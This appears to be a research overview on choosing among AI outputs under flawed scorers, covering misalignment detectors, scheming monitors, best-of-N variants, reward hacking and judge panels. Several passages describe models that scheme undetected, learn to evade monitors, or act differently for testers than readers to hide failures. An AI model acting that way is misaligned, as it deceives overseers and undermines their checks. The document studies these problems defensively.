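*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for discarding models that fail a misalignment test. In its example, only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of every 100 models, 9 are aligned and pass, and 9 are misaligned and pass. A developer who keeps trying new ideas until a model passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one, after training between five and six models on average.

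The example also assumes that a tiny change would let any misaligned model pass. Training on the test would then probably make that change without altering the model's goals, so the chance that the model is aligned would stay near 10%. The post compares two people who want to give a million pounds to a French speaker and test candidates by asking them to translate one sentence. One stops strangers and asks for the translation on the spot. The other advertises the test and the prize on a poster, which attracts people who look up the sentence. Only the first person can treat a pass as good evidence that a candidate speaks French.

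Discarding models until one passes follows the same logic as taking the first acceptable report. If the training ideas succeed or fail independently, a model that passes by chance is as likely to be aligned as any other that passes, however many models the developer has discarded. A comment under the post objects that the ideas probably aren't independent.

The objection is serious. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work, and otherwise none do. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance is 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps going until a model passes will always get one that does, but across all such attempts only 10% of those models will be aligned. Someone who ignores the earlier failures will therefore trust the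 final pass too much.

How well discarding works also depends on the quality of the test and the proportion of models that are aligned. According to the post, if 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* points out that any filter increases the share of models that scheme undetected. Suppose 60% of possible models are aligned, 30% scheme in ways the monitor catches and 10% scheme undetected. Removing the detectable schemers raises the aligned share to 86% and the undetected schemers' share to 14%. A comment on it notes that restarting training after each detection comes close to a perfect filter of this kind.

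Training against the monitor could do better or worse than this. Let R be the factor by which training improves the ratio of aligned models to undetected schemers. Undetected schemers become no more common than they were originally only if

R ≥ 1 + (share of detectable schemers / share of aligned models)

In the example, training is justified only if R is at least 1.5. If training teaches models to evade the monitor, R is below 1 and discarding is better. If training makes models more honest, R could be high enough, but nobody can reliably measure it because an undetected schemer looks like an aligned model.

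Critics of the discarding argument argue that training on a test early, before a model can fake its answers, might make aligned models much more common. If training raised their share from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off than with the filter, which gives 50%, even if the test became worthless afterwards. Discarding large models is also expensive, and few organisations would throw away five in a row. The case for discarding is therefore strongest when the test is easy to fool and the developer can afford to retrain. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more open to training on such measures, especially strong and varied ones, but agrees that they are much more useful for evaluation if developers keep them out of training.

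A detector can become less reliable even when it is kept out of training. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes preliminary experiments at Aether Research, in which Qwen3-8B could pass coding tests by writing in the expected answers. The researchers used one detector to penalise this cheating during training and tracked several others that they kept out of training. Some detectors were language models that read the output. Others were *probes*, which detect signs of cheating in a model's internal activity.

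Training against a probe made the language-model detectors worse at telling cheating from honest work. In one run, training against a weak language-model detector also made a stronger one worse, even though the stronger one wasn't used in training. It rated a random cheat as more suspicious than a random honest solution 99.6% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. But training against a strong detector made most of the others better. The experiments covered one model in one environment, with wide error bars, so which detectors get better or worse may differ elsewhere.

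Zhou found the same kind of damage when three judges jointly supplied the reward. A fourth judge, not used in training, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. Developers can also train on a check by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that there are many ways to put pressure on properties that were supposed to stay out of training. (The "CoT", or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning.) Developers also gradually train on a test by hand if they use its results to decide which training ideas to try next.

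### A generator that models its observer

The reassuring results about best-of-N depend on concealed failures being rare in single draws. Such failures may not be rare if the generator can predict what its observer will check, either because earlier training rewarded approval or because the generator has goals that approval would serve. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their scaling laws might not hold once models could manipulate the proxy score.

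Best-of-N still multiplies the probability of any behaviour by at most N, but the starting probability can be much higher. Suppose real successes remain at 9.9% of draws, while concealed failures that outscore everything else make up 5% instead of 0.1%. The best of 10 is then a concealed failure 40% of the time instead of 1%.

| | Concealed failures are 0.1% of draws | Concealed failures are 5% of draws |
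|---|---|---|
| Best of 10: concealed failure | 1.0% | 40% |
| Best of 10: real success | 64% | 40% |
| N with the most real successes | 45 | 10 |
| Real successes at that N | 94.7% | 40% |

Best-of-N now gives a real success at most about 40% of the time, whatever the N. Taking the first report that scores 8 or more raises this to 66%, but a third of the accepted reports are concealed failures.

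Such a generator also makes the starting rate harder to measure. Testing single draws gives an upper bound on the winner's failure rate only if the generator behaves the same way for the tester as for the reader. If it can tell that the tester will rerun the analysis and the reader won't, it could produce 3,000 sound reports in the test, and any number of the reader's candidates could still be concealed failures.

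## Can the selection rule be changed so that more samples keep helping?

Changing the selection rule helps, up to a point. Choosing less strictly by score, or picking at random from the top-scoring tenth of candidates, stops the selected candidate from getting steadily worse as N grows. Neither rule distinguishes concealed failures from real successes, so how many failures remain depends on the score. Penalising unfamiliar candidates or averaging several scorers removes some scoring errors, but not errors on normal-looking candidates or errors that all the scorers share. A judge that works out its own answer first catches many more errors, provided it can solve the task.

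### Softening the choice

*Soft best-of-N* draws and scores N candidates as usual, then picks one at random, with probability proportional to

e^(score/λ)

The constant λ is a temperature for the choice among candidates, not for the text generation. With λ near zero the rule is plain best-of-N, and with a very large λ it picks uniformly at random. At λ = 1, a report that scores 10 out of 10 is 7.4 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 8.

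If λ stays fixed while N grows, the results approach the exponential rule discussed earlier, which gets the highest average score for a given KL. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between this limit and the rule's actual output is at most

log(1 + v/N)

where v is the variance of e^(score/λ) over single draws, divided by the square of its average. The distance therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, and the paper also proves that no faster rate is possible in general. For the three kinds of report in the running example, v is about 12 at λ = 1, so the bound is 0.11 nats at N = 100 and 0.012 at N = 1,000. Halving λ raises v to about 130, and the same closeness then takes about eleven times as many draws.

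This theorem is about the proxy score, and the limit can be good or bad by the true standard. The table gives the limit for the running example, where visible failures score 2, real successes score 8 and concealed failures score 10.

| λ | Visible failure | Real success | Concealed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.6% | 67.6% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | under 0.01% | 64.5% | 35.5% |
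| near 0 (plain best-of-N) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At temperature λ = 1, the share of real successes settles at about 91% as N grows. This is slightly below the 94.7% that plain best-of-N reaches at N = 45, but it doesn't depend on stopping at the right N. It does depend on choosing the right λ, and a good λ may not exist. If visible failures scored 7 instead of 2, no λ would give more than 36% real successes in the limit, because any λ high enough to make concealed failures rare would also select too many visible ones. Plain best-of-N would still reach 94.7%, because it uses only the order of the scores.

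Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analysed when softening is worth it. They bound how far the winner's average true value falls short of the best answer the generator can produce. At large N, the bound for plain best-of-N depends on the scorer's largest error on any possible answer. The bound for the soft rule depends on an average error instead, which can be much smaller, but adds a cost of

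λ × log C

where 1/C is the probability that a single draw is one of the truly best answers. Softening gives the better bound when the scorer makes a few very large errors, and plain best-of-N does when the score is accurate.

This compares two upper limits, so it doesn't prove that the soft rule does better in any particular case. Softening can also add a lot to the bound. If one draw in 1,000 is truly best and scores run from 0 to 1, λ = 0.1 adds 0.69, so the bound guarantees little. Aminian and colleagues tested the rule more directly, using a generator with a billion parameters, prompts from a safety dataset and a language model's judgement as the true value. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening reduced the decline.

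### Picking from the top of a larger pool

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule, which draws N candidates, keeps the top N/M by score, and picks one of those at random. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, it picks at random from the best 100. This is a practical way to build a quantilizer with q = 1/M. In plain best-of-N, a larger N strengthens the selection. Here M sets that strength, and a larger N only locates the top 1/M more accurately.

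The table compares the share of real successes under the three rules in the running example.

| N | Plain best-of-N | Soft, λ = 1 | Random pick from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.1% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 93.4% | 87.1% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 91.5% | 95.2% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 91.2% | 97.8% |

Only the last rule keeps improving as N grows, towards a limit of 99%. About 1% of its picks are concealed failures at every N. As with the quantilizer earlier, the result depends on a setting that happens to suit the example. With M = 1,000, the rule would pick a concealed failure every time once N was large enough.

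Sriraman and Block's guarantee covers the general case. Let ε be the share of random pairs that the scorer puts in the wrong order, with half weight for pairs where only the score or only the true value is tied. Compare the rule with some better generator that one would like to match. Up to a constant factor, the rule's win rate falls short of that generator's by at most

(excess over M) + M × ε + 1/N

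The first term measures how much of the better generator's probability exceeds M times the original generator's. A rule that multiplies probabilities by at most M cannot reproduce this excess. The second term measures the damage from scoring errors. Only the third term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows.

In the running example, ε is about 0.11%, so M × ε is about 1.1% at M = 10, close to the actual rate of concealed failures. For plain best-of-N, the corresponding term is at least N × ε, which passes 100% before N reaches 1,000. Sriraman and Block say their variant eliminates reward hacking, meaning that its guarantee never gets worse as N grows, but the guarantee still includes the M × ε term.

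### Is plain best-of-N optimal?

Researchers disagree about whether plain best-of-N needs replacing. Huang and colleagues, whose 2025 paper introduced the coverage limit on selection, found it suboptimal even with the best choice of N. They proposed a rule that penalises moving far from the generator, measured by the *chi-squared divergence*, which reacts much more strongly than KL to large increases in probability. Sriraman and Block replied in March 2026 that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal, but the two results rest on different assumptions and can both be right.

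| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | High average true value | High win rate against a random draw |
| Assumption about the scorer | Small average squared error on the generator's draws | Few random pairs in the wrong order |
| Assumption about the generator | Small chi-squared divergence from the generator one would like to match | Little of that generator's probability more than M times the original's |
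| Plain best-of-N at the best N | Suboptimal, except when answers are simply right or wrong | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Rule that stays safe as N grows | Chi-squared penalty | Random pick from the top 1/M |

Whether more samples keep helping depends mostly on whether the aim is a high win rate or a high average true value. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss. Huang and colleagues' negative result relies on rare answers whose true value is very different from their score, and these hardly affect a win rate. Sriraman and Block also prove that a low rate of misordered pairs can't guarantee a good average true value.

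They defend the win rate by arguing that reward models learn from pairwise choices, so the size of a score may mean little. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a counterexample from safety. An answer that opens with a refusal and then provides the malicious instructions would probably beat one that provides them directly, but it is still unsafe. The average true value seems a better target than the win rate wherever a few bad selected answers could cause most of the harm, as with concealed failures.

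On the practical question there is less disagreement. According to Sriraman and Block, plain best-of-N with a tuned N mostly did better than the chi-squared rule in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, or did as well with fewer samples. They expect it to stay the dominant method where nobody needs a guarantee at large N, since their own variant requires someone to tune M. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.)

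In December 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average score possible at each KL divergence for a summarisation task and a safety task. Plain best-of-N stayed close to that limit for N up to 10,000, while three common training methods fell well short. But they used the same reward model to choose the winners and to measure them, so the result shows that best-of-N maximises a score efficiently, not what happens to the true value when the score is wrong.

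### Tuning N or the temperature

Each of these rules has a setting (N, λ or M) that someone must choose. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues proposed a method for choosing it, called HedgeTune, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes HedgeTune as using a small set of examples with known true values to choose how strongly to follow the proxy. Khalaf and colleagues also proposed *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of candidates instead of a fixed N. If scores are uniformly distributed, this closely approximates the exponential rule that soft best-of-N converges to.

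According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, Khalaf and colleagues prove that the true value inevitably declines under aggressive selection on a proxy. That result must depend on some condition, because the true value keeps rising with N when values are normally distributed and errors are normal and independent of them.

Wang and colleagues tested tuning of this kind on multiple-choice science questions with pictures. They paired a model that answered 63.4% of the questions correctly with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could set, and used 200 questions to choose the weight on the proxy. When the proxy was accurate, the tuned rule followed it. When the proxy was right 40% of the time or less, about as often as guessing, the best weight was zero and the rule became a random draw from the model.

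When the researchers also allowed negative weights, accuracy rose again for the worst proxies, because a scorer that is reliably wrong helps to rule answers out.

Tuning therefore protects against a bad score if the labelled examples include cases where the score is wrong. In the running example, 200 labelled reports have only an 18% chance of including a concealed failure. Without one, each increase in N appears to help, so tuning would select the largest N available. Thousands of school mathematics answers are easy to label because the correct answers are known, but labelling each data-analysis report requires a full rerun.

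### Penalising unfamiliar candidates

A different approach is to keep the highest-scorer rule and correct the score. If a reward model is reliable on ordinary answers and unreliable on strange ones, one can subtract a penalty for strangeness:

adjusted score = score − w × unfamiliarity

Here w sets the strength of the penalty. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use a second, smaller network to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They train it on ordinary answers from the generator to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. Its predictions should be less accurate for answers unlike those it trained on, so its error on a new answer serves as the penalty. Training it requires questions but no labels.

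They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and N up to 512, on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (difficult tasks of other kinds). The second network trained only on questions like those in GSM8K. The table gives accuracy at the best N and, after the slash, at N = 512.

| Candidates chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
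| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

When the reward model alone chose the answer, extra samples seriously reduced accuracy, and on BigBench-Hard nearly every answer chosen at N = 512 was wrong. The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K with the penalty as rising throughout, but their table shows it falling 1.5 points from its peak.

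On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave the best results. So the reward model's scores made selection worse there, and the penalty helped partly by reducing their influence.

Their examples suggest a partial explanation for the gain. The penalty moved one long, wrong answer from near the top of the reward model's ranking of 1,000 to 996th, and moved a short, correct answer to another question from 976th to first. The wrong answer had also ignored the required format for the final number, and Yu and colleagues think this affected the penalty. Some of the gain may therefore come from a preference for properly formatted answers, which would be less useful elsewhere.

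On GSM8K at N = 512, accuracy was 81.0% when the second network predicted the reward model's features and 74.9% when it predicted a random network's features, at the same penalty strength. Larger second networks predicted the features more accurately but made selection slightly worse, apparently because they had also learned to predict the features of strange answers.

Yu and colleagues prove that, when an answer's true value is a linear function of its features, the penalised winner beats the plain one by an amount that grows with √(log N). They also prove that the penalised winner's shortfall from the oracle becomes negligible relative to the oracle's value. Both results need strong conditions on the generator, the reward model and the second network. Yu's team considers Huang and colleagues' chi-squared rule too conservative in practice because it holds back all unusual answers equally,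 including the unusually good ones.

The penalty has a milder version of that problem, since a brilliant but unconventional report could score lower than a routine one. It also can't help with a concealed failure that looks routine. The report that leaves out the awkward rows without saying so may get a smaller penalty than a sound report with an unusual list of caveats.

### Combining several scorers

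If several observers score every candidate, averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. In the value-plus-error model, the less reliable observer's errors have a variance of 4, and true values have a variance of 1. The candidate this observer scores highest out of 100 has an expected true value of 1.12. Averaging the scores of four such observers with independent errors cuts the error variance to 1 and raises the expected true value to 1.77. But if half of each observer's error variance comes from a mistake they all share, averaging four observers raises it only to 1.34, and adding more observers can't raise it above 1.45.

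Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version for the exponential rule. When one averages n independently trained reward models, the average true value of the selected answers approaches what the models' long-run average score would give, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. A large ensemble therefore does as well as a perfect scorer if that long-run average is correct, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that the models share. Shared errors are likely because reward models often start from the same base model.

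Wang and colleagues have a formula for the simplest case, in which m equally good scorers jointly choose between a right and a wrong answer:

accuracy = Φ(√(m / (σ² × (1 + η(m − 1)))))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the spread of each scorer's preference for the right answer divided by the average preference, and η is the correlation between scorers. With σ = 1, a single scorer is right 84% of the time.

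| Number of scorers | Uncorrelated | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 96% | 89% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 92% |

Instead of averaging the judges' verdicts, a panel could require a majority or unanimous vote. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* proves that no such rule removes a weakness that all the judges fully share. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent. Then under any *monotone* rule, meaning one where an extra vote to accept never makes the panel reject, the panel is also more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. If a wrong answer is so plausible that every judge is nearly certain to accept it, the panel is nearly certain to accept it too.

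The proof assumes that one common signal drives all the judges, so how much it matters in practice depends on how true that is. In Zhou's coding data, the three-judge panel still did better than its strictest member, accepting 16% of wrong programs compared with 26%.

On school mathematics, requiring every judge on a panel to accept an answer helped little. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers, while its strictest member alone accepted 48%. After the generator had trained on one judge's approval, its errors became more convincing and these figures rose to 55% and 57%, which cut the panel's advantage from four percentage points to two.

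Wang and colleagues also tried using data to set the weights instead of weighting all scorers equally. Four small language models scored answers to GSM8K questions by the probability each model assigned to the text, and the researchers set the weights using 200 questions with known answers. The table gives accuracy averaged over N from 20 to 200.

| Generator | Single draw | Most successful plain best-of-N | Tuned combination |
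|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The tuned combination beat plain best-of-N by one to three points for the weaker generators but did not beat it for the strongest. For Gemma and Qwen2, tuning put most of the weight on Phi-3.5-mini, so much of the improvement over a single sample came from using a better model to select the output.

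### A judge that answers first

The judges in Zhou's experiments tended to accept plausible answers because they could see the answer while deciding. Telling a judge to solve the problem itself and to reject when unsure didn't fix this. On school mathematics, a judge with that instruction still accepted 72% of wrong answers after the generator had trained on its approval. When Zhou made the same judge write down its own answer before any comparison and accept only a matching candidate, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. Hiding the candidate altogether gave about the same rate, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

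A judge that commits to its own answer independently of the candidate can accept a wrong candidate only if it has made the same mistake. It can therefore accept wrong answers no more often than it gets those questions wrong itself, which was about 7% of the time here. The earlier acceptance rate of 72% was far above that limit, so the candidate must have been influencing the judge's supposedly independent solution.

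If the judge commits to just one answer per question, the share of questions with an accepted wrong winner can't exceed the share the judge gets wrong, however large N is. This is because every candidate the judge accepts is right when its own answer is right, and wrong when its own answer is wrong.

If a question has a single short answer, commit-first judging often makes the candidates unnecessary, because one could use the judge's answer instead. The method is more useful when a candidate contains more than the judge can easily produce, such as a full program or a detailed explanation, but then there may be no exact answer to match.

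Zhou tested this harder case with the 1,920 LiveCodeBench programs. The judge could see the candidate but had to sketch its own solution before scoring the candidate. The table shows the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true success rate at N = 16.

| Judge | Ordinary judging | Own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
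| Qwen3-14B | – | 0.225 |

Committing first cut the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24). It widened the smallest judge's gap, because that judge then compared the programs with its own solutions, which were mostly wrong. The results were similar when the judges had to write a complete runnable program instead of a sketch. The 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion one when it had to write a sketch, so a larger judge doesn't necessarily close the rest of the gap.

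The 8-billion-parameter judge's gap fell to zero for single draws but still rose to 0.227 at N = 16, so a judge that looks well calibrated on ordinary candidates can still overrate winners. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the winners improved, since a judge can narrow it by rejecting more programs.

The reader of the eight reports can't commit to a full answer without rerunning the analysis. Before opening any report, though, they could commit to something smaller, such as how many rows the cleaned data should have. This would catch the dropped rows if the reader knows the data well enough to estimate that number accurately. Zhou suggests extending the idea to open-ended work with committed checklists and executable tests, but hasn't tried either.

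### A check that selection never uses

Whichever rule developers choose, they need a way to tell when it stops working. Zhou's experiments used a *hidden check*, such as unit tests or a list of correct answers, that was not in the judge's instructions and did not affect which candidate won. If the judge's approval rises but results on the hidden check don't, the judge is overrating the winners.

Adding the hidden check to the score would probably improve selection, but the check would lose its value as a measurement, as it does when used in training. Selection would favour candidates that pass the check by luck or through its blind spots. A perfect check, such as a proof checker, is an exception because it has no blind spots. With an imperfect check, such as a set of tests, a reasonable compromise is to use some of the tests for selection and keep the rest hidden.

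A hidden check can also become less reliable if developers use it for tuning. Suppose they try 20 combinations of N, temperature and judge, and measure each on a separate set of 100 tasks. If every combination really succeeds half the time, the best one will appear to succeed about 59% of the time by luck. To measure its true success rate, they need tasks that weren't used to choose it.
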